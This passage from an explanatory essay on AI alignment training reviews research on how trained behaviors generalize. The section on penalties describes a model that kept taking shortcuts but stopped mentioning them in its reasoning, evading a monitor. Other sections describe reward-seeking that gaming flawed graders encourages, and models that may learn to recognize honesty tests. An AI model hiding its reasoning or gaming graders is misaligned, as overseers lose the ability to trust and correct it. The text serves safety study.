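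Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training. Prompts to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on the model trained on good traits than on the comparison model. Further training on bad medical advice made another model's answers about health much worse and severely damaged its behavior in other areas. The model trained on good traits held up somewhat better on health and far better in other areas. However, the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the resistance.

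This is good evidence that desirable behavior can spread beyond the situations used to teach it. But the published results are mostly average scores. An average is weak evidence about the rare situation in which an agent does real damage, just as a team's average result against familiar saboteurs is weak evidence about its worst result. The work also doesn't distinguish models that have become more honest from models that have become better at recognizing an honesty test.

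### What carries over and what doesn't

Anthropic's experiments suggest that what a model is trained on matters a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of reducing misbehavior in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases similar to a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Similarly, a robot can learn to cope with the adversary it trained against and still fall over when it meets a different one.

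Less direct training did better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test built from fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. This is probably because a model trained on reasons can apply them in new situations, while a model trained on examples can simply imitate them. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspected that KataGo had learned examples of the cyclic attack without learning the concept.

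This kind of success isn't yet routine. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey set out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's remark is consistent with the OpenAI results, because a model can improve on most benchmarks and still act out of character in many situations that no benchmark covers. But the remark is a reason not to treat any one success as proof that the problem is solved, especially since it comes from someone at the company that published *Teaching Claude Why*.

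### Penalties that hide the behavior

Training can also make a potential saboteur harder to recognize without making it safer. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run where this happened by accident. A penalty meant for shortcuts in a model's actions was also applied to its written reasoning.

Under the penalty, the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall therefore did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, though anyone monitoring only its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

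The chess imposters' tactics similarly evolved to escape detectors that looked for certain wording. The chess researchers searched for such tactics on purpose, while in Google's case evasion emerged from training. Training rewarded the model for avoiding a visible sign of bad behavior, and the easiest way to do that was to stop writing about the behavior. A developer who trains a model against a detector may in effect be training it to evade that detector.

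### Varied training can favor the wrong habit

In the games, training against varied opponents usually made the defended agent more robust, but there is reason to be careful about training potential saboteurs in varied situations. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

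For example, suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that earns reward only there can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such habit can be reinforced at most 100 times. A habit of looking for whatever the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes either way, so variety gives it an advantage over habits that work in only one environment.

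Honesty can also work everywhere, as long as graders reward it. Honesty and reward-seeking produce the same behavior whenever the grader is accurate, so training can't favor one over the other in those episodes. But when a grader makes mistakes, an honest model loses reward that a reward-seeking model collects, so every environment with a flawed grader pushes the model further toward reward-seeking.

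In both settings, variety weakens habits that are useful in only one place and strengthens those that are useful in most. The player in Simple Push probably kept the habit of ignoring meaningless symbols, which made it harder to exploit. A language model could keep a general tendency to be honest, or one to focus on how it is being scored. The agents on OpenAI's message board plainly focused on scoring, though METR's investigation didn't cover how their training had produced this tendency. Adding more environments won't correct it if their graders can be fooled in the same way.
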